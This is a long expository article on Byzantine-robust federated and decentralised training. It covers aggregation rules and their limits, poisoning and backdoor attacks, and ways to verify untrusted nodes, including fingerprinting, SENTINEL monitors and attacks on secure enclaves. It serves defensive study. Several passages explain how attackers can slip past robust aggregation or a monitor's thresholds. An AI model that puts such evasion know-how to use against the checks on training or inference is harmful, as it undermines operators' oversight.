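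Momentum reduces this noise by having each node send a running average of its gradients instead of only the latest one. The average is mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ, where gₜ is the latest gradient and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.9 and the noise is independent from round to round, the noise in the running average settles at about 23% of its original size. A hostile node's slight push in the same direction every round is then harder to mistake for noise. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier rule that combines momentum with clipping to resist such attacks. Momentum can't remove differences that come from the nodes' data, because those don't average out over time.

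Nearest-neighbour mixing works on both kinds of difference. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including that update, and then applies one of the rules above. In the example, n − f is five, and the five updates closest to any honest update are the honest ones, so each honest update becomes (2.4, 2.4). The hostile updates become (9.8, −3). The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then return exactly (2.4, 2.4). *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing such defences, lets researchers apply mixing before any of its rules.

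The result is exact only because the hostile updates were so far away. Wang and colleagues point out that mixing adds computation and provably improves a rule only if the hostile share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than a ninth. A related method, bucketing, first averages the updates in small random groups. With groups of two, one hostile node can spoil a pair, so a rule that could tolerate almost half the nodes being hostile can tolerate only a quarter in the worst case.

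### Attacks inside the normal spread

Suppose the two hostile nodes send (3, 0) instead of (20, −10). Neither number looks odd, because one honest node also sent a 3 for the first parameter and another sent a 0 for the second. The median is still (3, 2), so its error is unchanged. Krum does much worse. Each hostile update is at distance zero from the other and at squared distances of 1 and 5 from its nearest honest neighbours. Its score is therefore 6, lower than the 8 of (3, 3), so Krum returns a hostile update. Mixing is no longer exact either, since the five updates closest to (3, 3) now include a hostile one.

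*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) describes an attack that shifts every parameter at once. The attacker uses the nodes it controls to estimate the average and standard deviation of the honest updates. All its nodes then send the average plus a small multiple of the standard deviation. Later attacks start from a harmful direction and search for the largest step that the server's rule for combining updates will still accept. In another approach, hostile nodes copy one honest node's update so that its data count several times.

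Each of these shifts is small, but the same shift can recur in every round. Untargeted attacks aim only to lower accuracy. A backdoor attack trains the model to behave normally except on inputs with a feature the attacker has chosen, such as a particular phrase, so the damage may not show up as lower accuracy.

### How different data lower the limit

With identical data and no noise, all honest gradients would be the same, and the server could find the right answer as long as most nodes were honest. The more the honest nodes differ, the more room a hostile node has. Allouah and colleagues worked out how much this costs, using two constants, G and B. They assume that at every setting of the model,

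average squared distance of the honest gradients from their average ≤ G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)².

G covers disagreement that remains even at the best model, where the average honest gradient is zero, while B covers disagreement that grows as the model moves away from that point. Earlier theory mostly used G alone, which fails on simple problems. Suppose two honest nodes fit a line y = θx. One has the single data point x = 1, y = 0, and the other has x = 0, y = 1. Their gradients are θ and 0, so the average is θ/2 and each node's gradient differs from it by θ/2. This difference grows without limit with θ, so no fixed G can cover it, but G = 0 and B = 1 match it exactly.

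Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

This fraction is the breakdown point. Below it, the error that any method must allow for is at least

(1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G².

The error is the gap between the honest nodes' average loss and its minimum, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around that minimum. The theorem covers smooth, bowl-shaped losses. For the irregular losses of neural networks, a similar bound limits how close training can get to a point where the gradient is zero.

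The middle factor shows how quickly the situation worsens. With ten nodes it takes these values.

| Hostile nodes out of ten | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | No guarantee |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | No guarantee |
| 4 | 2 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

When B is 1, going from two hostile nodes to three raises the minimum error sixfold, from 0.5 to 3 times G²/8μ, and with four there is no guarantee. The limit of one third is the same as for agreement without signatures, but the cause is different, since here every node communicates with one honest server.

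Like the argument about the three controllers, the proof sets up two scenarios that the server cannot tell apart. There are ten nodes, three of them hostile. Nodes 1 to 3 send gradients that pull the model towards a distant point z. Nodes 8 to 10 pull it just as strongly towards zero, and nodes 4 to 7 pull it very weakly towards zero. In the first scenario, nodes 8 to 10 are hostile, and the best model for the honest nodes is close to z because nodes 4 to 7 pull so weakly. In the second, nodes 1 to 3 are hostile, and the best model is at zero. The server receives the same messages in both scenarios, so whatever model it chooses will be far from the best one in at least one of them.

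G limits how far away z can be, and B limits how weak the middle group's pull can be compared with the others'. Once the hostile share reaches 1/(2 + B²), the middle group's pull can be arbitrarily weak and z arbitrarily far away, so the error is unbounded.

Allouah and colleagues also tested the theory on small problems. In one experiment, seven honest workers, each holding a single data point, fitted a linear regression alongside three Byzantine workers. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. Training succeeded under four attacks, though more slowly than without attackers. Theory based on G alone had provided no guarantee for this task.

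In another experiment, ten honest workers, each with images of only one digit, trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Four rules, all with mixing, consistently failed once more than a quarter of the workers were hostile. A breakdown point of a quarter would correspond to B² = 2. But the rules themselves may have caused part of the failure, because Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that works right up to the theoretical limit.

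Both constants depend on how the data are divided. A company that owns all its training data can shuffle them before handing them out, which makes G and B small. Federated clients can't do this, but they may be able to use more data per round. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* that, for regression, B² shrinks in proportion to the number of fresh samples each client uses per round. With enough samples, the extra condition that B imposes on the rule disappears. However, they assume that the inputs have the same overall statistics at every honest client, so their result does not apply to the two nodes above, one of which only sees x = 1 and the other x = 0. More data also cannot remove the error that arises when the best model differs between clients.

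Letting each client keep part of its own model can remove the permanent error that arises when clients differ. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) have clients share most of the network while each keeps its own final layer. The server uses a robust rule to combine only the shared parts. The paper proves that this error vanishes if one shared part can serve all the honest clients.

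### How many hostile clients do real systems face?

Most of this research tests defences with 20% to 50% of the clients hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, argued that such figures make no sense for large deployments. Google's phone keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. They proposed ceilings of 0.1% for attackers who can only feed false data to the training program on a phone, and 0.01% for those who break into the phone and rewrite its updates. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost an attacker $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 a device, before paying any engineers. They note that such engineers could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

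They then ran untargeted attacks at these levels against plain averaging. Accuracy on the photographs fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with false data and to 82.9% with rewritten updates. On a set of shopping records, it fell from 85.4% to 85.3% with false data and to 76.4% with rewritten updates. For handwriting, the paper's introduction gives the loss from rewritten updates as ten percentage points, but its results section gives it as about two. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, because the server picks so few clients per round that it seldom picks a hostile one.

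That conclusion overstates the robustness of plain averaging. With 25 or 50 clients per round and 500 to 1,000 rounds, a hostile share of 0.01% means only one to three hostile updates per run. The study also scored each run by the model's best accuracy in any round. If a hostile update ruined a model halfway through, the model would keep its earlier score, so the figures for rewritten updates partly measure how far training got before the first one arrived.

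The evidence for simple defences is much better. Norm-bounding shortens any update longer than a fixed limit and then averages the updates, so it needs about as much computation as plain averaging. With 1% of clients hostile, it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, about the same as the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% hostile, it lost less than 5%, while the other two lost nothing. Capping how much data each client may contribute also made false data largely harmless.

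Critics have questioned both ceilings. The higher one matters only if false data are a weak form of attack. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied systems that learn a personal model for each user alongside a shared one. They proved that any false-gradient attack on these systems that settles down over time has an equally harmful counterpart that uses only false data, so an attacker would not need to break into anything. The proof requires bowl-shaped losses and a system that eventually gives any user who supplies enough data the personal model they want. It also puts no limit on how much false data the attacker may need, so it does not overturn the experiments with capped data, although a small amount was enough in a test that Farhadkhani and colleagues ran. They also found a simple protection. The systems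 they attacked penalise the squared distance between each personal model and the shared one. Penalising a smoothed version of the plain distance instead limits any one user's influence on the shared model.

The cost estimate assumes that each hostile client is a real phone. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) point out that software can imitate many phones on one machine, so an attacker can cheaply create more than 10% of the clients in a system with weak sign-up checks. They also describe a mixed attack, in which the attacker breaks into a few real devices, uses their data to train an image generator, and gives the generated data to many fake clients. Their paper doesn't really contradict the earlier one, in which Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assumed that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that attackers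 could not inject fakes on that scale into the keyboard, but think that apps built on third-party software may be vulnerable.

Percentages also mean something different in small networks. Ten per cent of the 330 nodes that trained Pluralis-8B would be 33 machines, but in a group of ten hospitals it would be one hospital. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a break-in at such an institution unlikely because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. But contracts don't prevent chip faults, and a single faulty node can distort a plain average as badly as a hostile one.

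A newer study, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), partly supports the sceptics. It tested six backdoor attacks against a server that used plain averaging with no defence. Between 1% and 10% of clients were hostile, clients were selected at random, data was uneven and connections were unreliable. Several attacks that looked almost unbeatable under ideal conditions became weak or erratic, especially on tabular data. One succeeded on shopping records only at a setting where the model's normal accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. However, several backdoors still worked well on images and text.

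Some of Chen and colleagues' arguments overstate how hard an attack is. They put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 1 in 100,000 when the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, but that is the chance that one particular client is picked all five times. An attacker who controls ten clients out of a hundred gets at least one of them picked in about two-thirds of rounds, and has about a 13% chance of doing so in each of five consecutive rounds.

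*XFED* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that does not require hostile clients to coordinate. In tests with 10,000 clients, 1% of them selected each round, the damage grew with the share of hostile clients until the model was nearly unusable. But the hostile shares tested ranged from 1% to 30%, so even the lowest was ten times the higher of the two ceilings.

Operators have mostly sided with the sceptics, or at least have not acted on the research. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer any of the robust rules.

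For a phone keyboard with strong checks on who can join, the evidence supports norm-bounding and a cap on data as protection against untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not cover backdoors, so the evidence does not show that these measures stop them. Open networks and small groups need aggregation rules that can withstand a much larger share of hostile nodes.

Random selection can also leave a round without an honest majority. If a fifth of all clients are hostile and the server picks ten, at least half of those ten will be hostile in about one round in thirty, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can help in those rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues listed guarantees for this setting as an open problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) gives a method with such a guarantee,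 which clips the change in the gradient from one step to the next to limit the damage from a round with a hostile majority.

### Better clipping and larger models

Clipping shortens a hostile update but leaves it pointing in the direction the attacker chose, a weakness that Wang and colleagues analysed in 2026. In one of their examples, ten honest clients send points scattered around (0, 0) and nine hostile ones send points near (10, 10). A clipping rule that starts at the honest clients' average drifts away from it and settles on a wrong value. Their alternative ignores updates beyond a certain distance, and in the same example it converges to the honest average. It beat competing rules in most of their tests on standard image sets. However, a cut-off that is too tight would also exclude honest clients with unusual data.

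Large models are also vulnerable to small changes spread across many parameters. An attacker who shifts each of a million parameters by 0.1 moves the model by a total distance of 100, although no single change looks suspicious. The coefficient κ does not rule this out, because it compares the error with the spread of honest updates summed over all parameters. A stronger class of rules limits the error by the spread in the single direction where honest updates vary most. If a million parameters are equally noisy, that limit is a thousand times tighter. Such rules used to be too slow for neural networks. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents the first whose running time grows only slightly faster than the size of its input. In its experiments, the rule neutralised many existing attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

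Strong rules can also remove patterns that someone wanted the model to learn. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) studies clients that jointly fine-tune a language model, some of them on text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets its owner recognise the text. A model trained on enough watermarked text picks up the pattern. But the updates from watermarked data form a distinct cluster, so a strong rule treats them much like an attack, and a dishonest server could use it to erase the watermark. The same could presumably happen to a dialect or a medical specialty that only a few clients write about, since the rule doesn't account for why a group of updates is different.

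Groups that fine-tune large language models together usually freeze the original parameters and train a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) studies hostile participants in this setting. LoRA updates are much smaller than updates to the whole model, so a group can use combining rules that require more computation. But the limit set by Allouah and colleagues doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so smaller updates alone don't raise the share of hostile nodes that a group can tolerate.

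Other researchers have applied the same rules to scores instead of gradients. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) uses the median and the trimmed mean to combine ratings of language-model answers when some raters may be malicious. *RoPoLL* (2026) does something similar for panels of language models that judge other models' work, and proves guarantees for small panels. Errors have less opportunity to build up in a panel, which has a handful of judges and votes once, than in a training run, which may have thousands of workers and rounds. The guarantees do not yet account for judges that make the same mistakes, which is a serious gap because models with similar training may share blind spots.

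## Checking that a node did the work it claims

A median or trimmed mean works because the honest nodes all estimate the same quantity, so a false value stands out. This comparison is impossible when each node computes a different part of one result. Pluralis-8B, which strangers trained on consumer GPUs, divided the work this way using pipeline parallelism. The developers split the model into stages, each a group of layers. A node in the first stage turns a batch of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and sends them to a node in the second stage, which does the next part of the calculation. After the last stage, gradients travel back through the stages.

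If a node in the fifth stage sends false activations, the sixth stage has nothing to compare them with. Other nodes hold copies of the fifth stage, but they process different batches, so their activations should differ. The median of the activations for eight unrelated texts would not represent any of those texts. Robust rules such as the median still help at one step, when nodes with copies of the same stage combine their parameter gradients.

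False activations can ruin a model. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a quarter of the nodes in each stage hostile. When the hostile nodes sent zeros, the model finished with a loss of 11.76, about the same as guessing at random among 128,000 tokens. A run without attackers finished with a loss of 3.82.

Similarly, people who pay a stranger to run a language model can't tell from the one answer they receive whether the provider ran the model they paid for or a cheaper one.

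### Two honest machines can give different results

Checking a node's work is harder because honest machines don't always produce exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among many cores, and different types of GPU split them differently. The resulting small differences can grow as they pass through an AI model's layers.

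The most efficient way to compare two large results is to compare their hashes, short codes computed from the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the hash completely, so two honest nodes can appear to disagree because their GPUs add numbers in different orders. Designers can force every machine to add in the same order, which slows the work, or accept small differences, which lets a dishonest node alter its results by the same margin.

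### Repeating all or some of the work

The simplest check is to give every job to two nodes and compare the results. This also catches faulty chips, but it halves the network's capacity. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the speed of one training setup at 6,483 tokens per second with duplication and 12,966 without. A mismatch also doesn't show which node is wrong, and two nodes with the same owner can submit the same fake result.

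Checking a random sample takes much less computation than repeating every job. Suppose a trusted checker repeats a random 1% of jobs, chosen after the nodes have submitted their results. The checker has a 1% chance of catching a node that fakes one job, and about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching one that fakes 300. This can deter a node that cheats to save money. If each fake saves the node $1 and it loses a deposit of more than about $100 when caught, cheating loses money on average.

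Checking a random sample of a node's work gives little protection if a single fake result can do serious damage. Repeating 1% of the work gives a 1% chance of catching a single fake, and a 95% chance requires repeating 95% of the work. Dolatabadi and colleagues rejected random sampling for pipeline training because some attacks do serious damage within a few steps.

### Finding the first wrong step

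*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to settle disagreements between providers without a majority vote. A client gives the same job to two or more providers, and each returns a hash of its result. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee, which can be the client's own modest computer, looks for the first point where the providers' calculations diverged.

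Suppose the job is 8,000 training steps and each provider saves the state of the model every 400 steps. The providers send hashes of these 20 checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. The providers rerun the 400 steps leading up to that checkpoint, saving the state every 20 steps, and then rerun the 20 steps that contain the first difference, saving the state after each one. They have now repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the job, and the referee knows the first step where their results differ.

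Each step is a fixed sequence of operators, such as matrix multiplications, and the providers supply hashes of every operator's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operator where the providers' hashes differ. If the inputs differ, the earlier hashes show which provider has contradicted its previous report. If only the outputs differ, the referee runs that operator itself, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

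An honest provider always wins such a dispute, no matter how many dishonest ones it faces, because the referee checks the calculation instead of counting votes. If all the providers are dishonest, the client gets a wrong result. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as providers renting from the same data centre could.

The method requires honest providers to produce results that match bit for bit, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that performs additions in a fixed order. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, RepOps added 67% to training time on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% on the older T4. Two providers together therefore use about 3.3 times the GPU time of ordinary training on the A100 and 9.5 times on the T4. The library also supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, which rules out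 large training runs.

### Fingerprints of intermediate values

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Checking the answer is faster, since the checker already has all the tokens and can pass them through the model together. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in speed. Every 32 tokens, the provider packs the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer into a 258-byte fingerprint. Storing all the last-layer activations for those tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The checker runs the model over the prompt and answer and compares its own activations with the fingerprint.

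The method uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The checker rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match. Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 exponents. When the provider secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 differed, and when it used another model, at least 125 did. In these tests, the checker accepted every honest run and rejected every altered one. But Ong and colleagues used the same honest runs to help set the thresholds, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than the wide gap between honest and altered runs.

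Smaller changes are harder to detect. TOPLOC could barely distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, and it may miss slight fine-tuning. A provider can also generate the answer with a small model and then run the large model over it once to obtain a genuine fingerprint, because the fingerprint shows only that the large model processed the answer.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a check against this trick. Verifiers work out which token the large model would have chosen and compare it with the token in the answer. This is straightforward if the model always picks its most likely token, but if it picks partly at random, the verifiers must reproduce the same random choices.

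TOPLOC needs a checker that others trust, while VeriLLM spreads the checking among many nodes. Because most answers are honest, a verifier could approve everything without running the model and usually be right. To prevent this, VeriLLM makes each verifier publish a hash of its own recalculated values before it sees the provider's. A random draw then decides which values the verifier must reveal. A verifier that skipped the work cannot reveal correct values and loses its deposit.

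If a fraction α of the values are wrong, n random samples miss all of them with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. With 5% wrong, 138 samples reduce that probability to less than one in a thousand. If only one value in a million is wrong, reaching the same probability takes almost seven million samples. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a provider that swapped the model, because the swap changes many values, but a poor way to catch a single altered number.

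VeriLLM also has to allow for rounding differences. In one test, a Mac and an Nvidia GPU ran the same model, and about 3% of 1,024 compared values had different exponents. When the GPU ran a compressed version instead, the share rose to about 17%. Wang and colleagues report detection rates above 99.8% for four kinds of cheating, including compressed models and lazy verifiers.

The paper estimates that checking an answer takes about 1% as much work as generating it, and reports an average of 0.78%. Its own timings show a higher overhead. The verifiers' calculation took 2.4% of the total time for a request, and recording the results on a blockchain took another 1.1%. The paper's formula for the overhead divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer, which gives 80% for the request in that test, with 512 tokens in the prompt and 128 in the answer. The measured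 overhead is still low, but 1% is not a reliable figure for every request, especially if several verifiers check it.

The design assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest, but a small committee judges each answer. If 30% of verifiers are hostile, a random committee of five has a hostile majority about one time in six. A provider can appeal a rejection to a larger committee, but a cheating provider has no reason to appeal when a hostile committee accepts its answer. In that case, Wang and colleagues rely on an honest verifier to submit a mathematical proof of the error.

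### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a short certificate that a program produced a particular output. It can hide private data used in the calculation. Producing a valid certificate for a false result is practically impossible, so anyone can check the result without having to trust any node.

The drawback is that making the proof takes 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, or more, according to Arun and colleagues. Even a hundredfold improvement would leave the proof needing 100 times as much computation as the work it checks. Arun and colleagues cite systems from 2024 that took over a minute to prove one pass through a model with only 125 million parameters, and about 15 minutes to prove one training step. At that rate, proving a run of 5,000 steps would take 52 days. Ong and colleagues estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter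 model would take about 23 days.

Floating-point arithmetic is also a problem for these proof systems. Most of them require developers to rewrite the model as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of simple operations. According to Ong and colleagues, this conversion reduces the model's quality and prevents providers from using their fastest software. The proof then covers the converted model rather than the one GPUs normally run.

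### Attestation and the attacks on secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The processor can sign a report on the software it is running, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote user can check this report, called an attestation, to identify the software without repeating any work. The attestation doesn't show that the software is free of bugs or that its inputs were good.

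In 2025, researchers showed that anyone with physical access to a machine could defeat this protection cheaply. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack that used a module costing less than €50 to extract data from servers with Intel and AMD enclaves. Battering RAM and another attack, WireTap, worked on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail, which followed in October, works on the newer DDR5.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a small circuit board, placed between a memory module and its socket, records the encrypted data passing through. The processor's encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same place always produces the same encrypted value. The attacker can build a dictionary of these values, watch the processor sign a single report, and work out the secret signing key. With that key, the attacker can sign a false report about any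 software on any machine.

Chuang and colleagues used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The team also passed Nvidia's attestation check with a report from a different computer, while running the GPU work with no protection.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) places such physical attacks outside the scope of its enclaves' protection. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to stop. Intel's position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but it leaves an open network exposed because the network needs protection from the people who own the machines. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain projects had relied on enclaves for this protection.

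A newer attack shows that better encryption alone would not fix the problem. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small board that blocks some writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if they were new, because the encryption does not check whether data are current. The researchers used this on Intel's TDX enclaves to forge attestation reports.

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Several projects have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only processors on an approved list. But a user can check a genuine server and still end up connected to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar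 of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and that none prevented this diversion.

### Which check fits which job

| Method | What the checker needs | What a pass shows | Extra computing | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duplication | The whole job, run twice | Two nodes got the same result | 100% | At least one of the two nodes |
| Random re-checking | A sample of jobs | Frequent faking is unlikely | The share checked, such as 1% | The checker |
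| Dispute resolution | Hashes of results and, in a dispute, of individual steps | The result is correct | 100%, plus the cost of exact reproducibility | One provider and the referee |
| Fingerprints | The prompt, the answer and some activations | The right model processed the answer | A few per cent in VeriLLM's test | The checker, or most verifiers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof | The stated calculation gave this output | About 10,000 times the job | The mathematics |
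| Attestation | A signed report | The reported software is running | Low | The manufacturer and whoever holds the machine |

None of these checks shows that the data were good, since a client that trains correctly on false data would pass them all. In federated learning, a server also can't check a client's work by repeating it, because it doesn't have the client's data.

For an ordinary question to a language model, fingerprints offer the best balance of overhead and protection. Pipeline training is harder to check because the next stage needs each result immediately, so a false one can spread right away. SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research presented in March 2026, looks for statistically unusual outputs instead of repeating the work.

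### How SENTINEL works

The project's owner runs verifier nodes between the stages, and all activations and gradients pass through them. Training begins with a warm-up of 1,000 steps using only honest nodes, when the verifiers start a moving average of each stage's activations. Each update gives a weight of 0.9 to the previous value and 0.1 to the average of the stage's nodes at the current step. A similar average for the gradients uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

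After the warm-up, a verifier compares each node's output with the moving average using four measures: the average absolute difference, the squared difference after rescaling, the share of numbers with the opposite sign, and the difference between the overall distributions of values. Each measure detects attacks that others miss.

The verifier then compares each distance with those it accepted over the previous 100 steps. It flags a node if its distance differs from their median by at least k times the gap between the upper and lower quartiles. For example, if k is 1.5, the median is 10 and the quartiles are 9 and 11, the threshold is 1.5 × 2 = 3, so the verifier flags distances of 7 or less and 13 or more. It adjusts k during training to keep false alarms below a target such as 1%.

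False activations also make the outputs of later stages look wrong, so the verifier signals the verifiers of those stages not to count that batch against their own nodes. During the backward pass, the verifiers send the nodes the moving average of the gradients instead of the corrupted ones, and training continues.

A node that exceeds the threshold by a factor of 100 is banned at once. Each smaller violation adds one to the node's count, and the node is banned if the count reaches five. The verifier subtracts one after 100 clean steps in a row, because even honest nodes trigger occasional alarms over a long run. This rule also lets an attacker cheat mildly about once every 100 steps without being banned, although the verifiers still replace the gradients for each batch they flag.

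### How well it detects attackers

Dolatabadi and colleagues report that they successfully trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to 176 nodes, and that their F1 scores for detecting attackers were consistently above 90%. An F1 score is high only if the verifiers catch most attackers and ban few honest nodes. Their detailed results are more mixed.

| Model size | Nodes | Attack | F1 |
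|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 128 | False activations, one kind at a time | 88–100% |
| 0.6 billion | 128 | False gradients, one kind at a time | 0–100% |
| 0.6 billion | 128 | Mixed | 87–90% |
| 0.6 billion | 256 | False activations, one kind at a time | 41–100% |
| 1.2 billion | 64 | False activations, one kind at a time | 0–100% |
| 4 billion | 176 | Mixed false activations | 79.6% |

In the 4-billion-parameter run, the verifiers missed almost a third of the attackers, but the final loss was 3.71, close to the 3.67 of a run without attackers. The attacks that scored zero also did little harm. Reversing the signs of some or all gradients, for example, went undetected but raised the loss only from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. Under the assumptions of a theorem in the paper, attackers who stay below a fixed threshold can push the result away from a good solution only by an amount proportional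 to that threshold. However, a low loss does not rule out a backdoor, and the paper leaves backdoors to other defences.

Detection depends heavily on the moving average. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared nodes only with the current step's average, F1 fell from 100% to 37.5% in one test, and the loss rose from 3.83 to 6.25. They also tested attackers that knew the method, kept their own moving average and pushed their outputs slowly in one direction. The verifiers caught all of them, which is encouraging, but this is only one strategy. The practical system also updates its thresholds from outputs it has accepted, so a patient attacker might gradually widen them. The theorem assumes a fixed threshold and does not cover this case.

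### What SENTINEL takes for granted

SENTINEL needs verifiers that everyone can trust, since a hostile one could alter any message or ban honest nodes. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a verifier costs $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a training node, so the network's owner can afford to run them. But the network then depends on its owner, and Dolatabadi and colleagues leave volunteer verifiers to future work.

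The honest warm-up also requires the owner to have enough machines to run the whole model before strangers join. Dolatabadi and colleagues give the example of a 40-layer model that starts on 40 of the owner's nodes and then adds 280 volunteers, so the owner supplies 12.5% of the nodes. The owner must also keep the first and last stages, which handle the data and compute the loss. Pluralis-8B already worked this way, so these conditions are realistic for a company with many volunteers, but not for a network without an owner.

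The hardest assumption to guarantee is that fewer than half of the nodes in each stage are hostile. The main experiments used 16 stages of eight nodes, with exactly two hostile nodes in each stage. Placing the same 32 hostile nodes at random among the 128 would have given about a five-in-six chance that at least one stage had four or more, which would violate the assumption.

The paper includes a formula for how many attackers a network can tolerate under random assignment. With b attackers, p stages and d nodes per stage, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if

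b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)).

For 16 stages of eight nodes each and a 95% guarantee, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula provides no guarantee. If a quarter of all nodes are hostile, the formula requires at least 47 nodes per stage. The owner of a smaller network can't solve this by spreading the attackers evenly across stages, because the owner doesn't know which nodes are hostile.

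## Deciding which nodes to admit and rely on

SENTINEL works only while hostile nodes are a minority in every stage of the pipeline, and the robust rules for combining updates have similar limits. The number of hostile nodes a network has to tolerate depends partly on which nodes it admits and what it lets them do.

Suppose a company's software agent needs a contract translated and finds a translation agent run by a stranger. The company must establish who the stranger is (identity), which files the translation agent may open (authorization), how good its earlier work was (reputation), and whether to give it this contract today (trust). Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a stranger with a verified identity may still be dishonest, and a translation agent with an excellent record still has no need for access to payroll files.

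*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reputation from trust. Reputation is an agent's public, verifiable history, while trust is private because each delegator (the party handing over a task) sets its own threshold for each task. An agent with a high reputation can still fall below the threshold for a high-stakes task.

One way to set the threshold is to compare the gain from success with the loss from failure. If a good translation is worth $10 and a bad one costs $10, relying on the agent is worthwhile on average when its chance of success is above 50%. If a bad translation would cost $990, the chance has to be above 99%.

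### Names and permissions

The usual proof of identity is a certificate, a file in which an authority states that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular party. The authority signs the file, and the node proves that it holds the key by signing a fresh random message. Agents can also publish signed descriptions of themselves. In Agent2Agent, a Google protocol for messages between agents, an "agent card" describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not how well the agent performs. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) notes that certificates have the same limit, since they establish who operates a service but not how well it performs.

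The standard rule for permissions is least privilege, which gives a node only the access its task requires. The translation agent might get permission to read one file for one hour. If it hires another agent to check the legal terms, Tomašev and colleagues would let it pass on only the access the check requires, so compromising the last agent in the chain exposes little. Narrow permissions also limit the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks an honest agent into misusing its legitimate access.

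A zero-trust network checks a node's identity, permissions and current condition on every request, which may include a fresh attestation of its software. Older company networks often checked a machine once, at the boundary, and then let it reach most of what was inside. Under zero trust, an attacker who captures one node can't move freely through the network, but the node can still do harm within its permissions, for example by mistranslating the contract.

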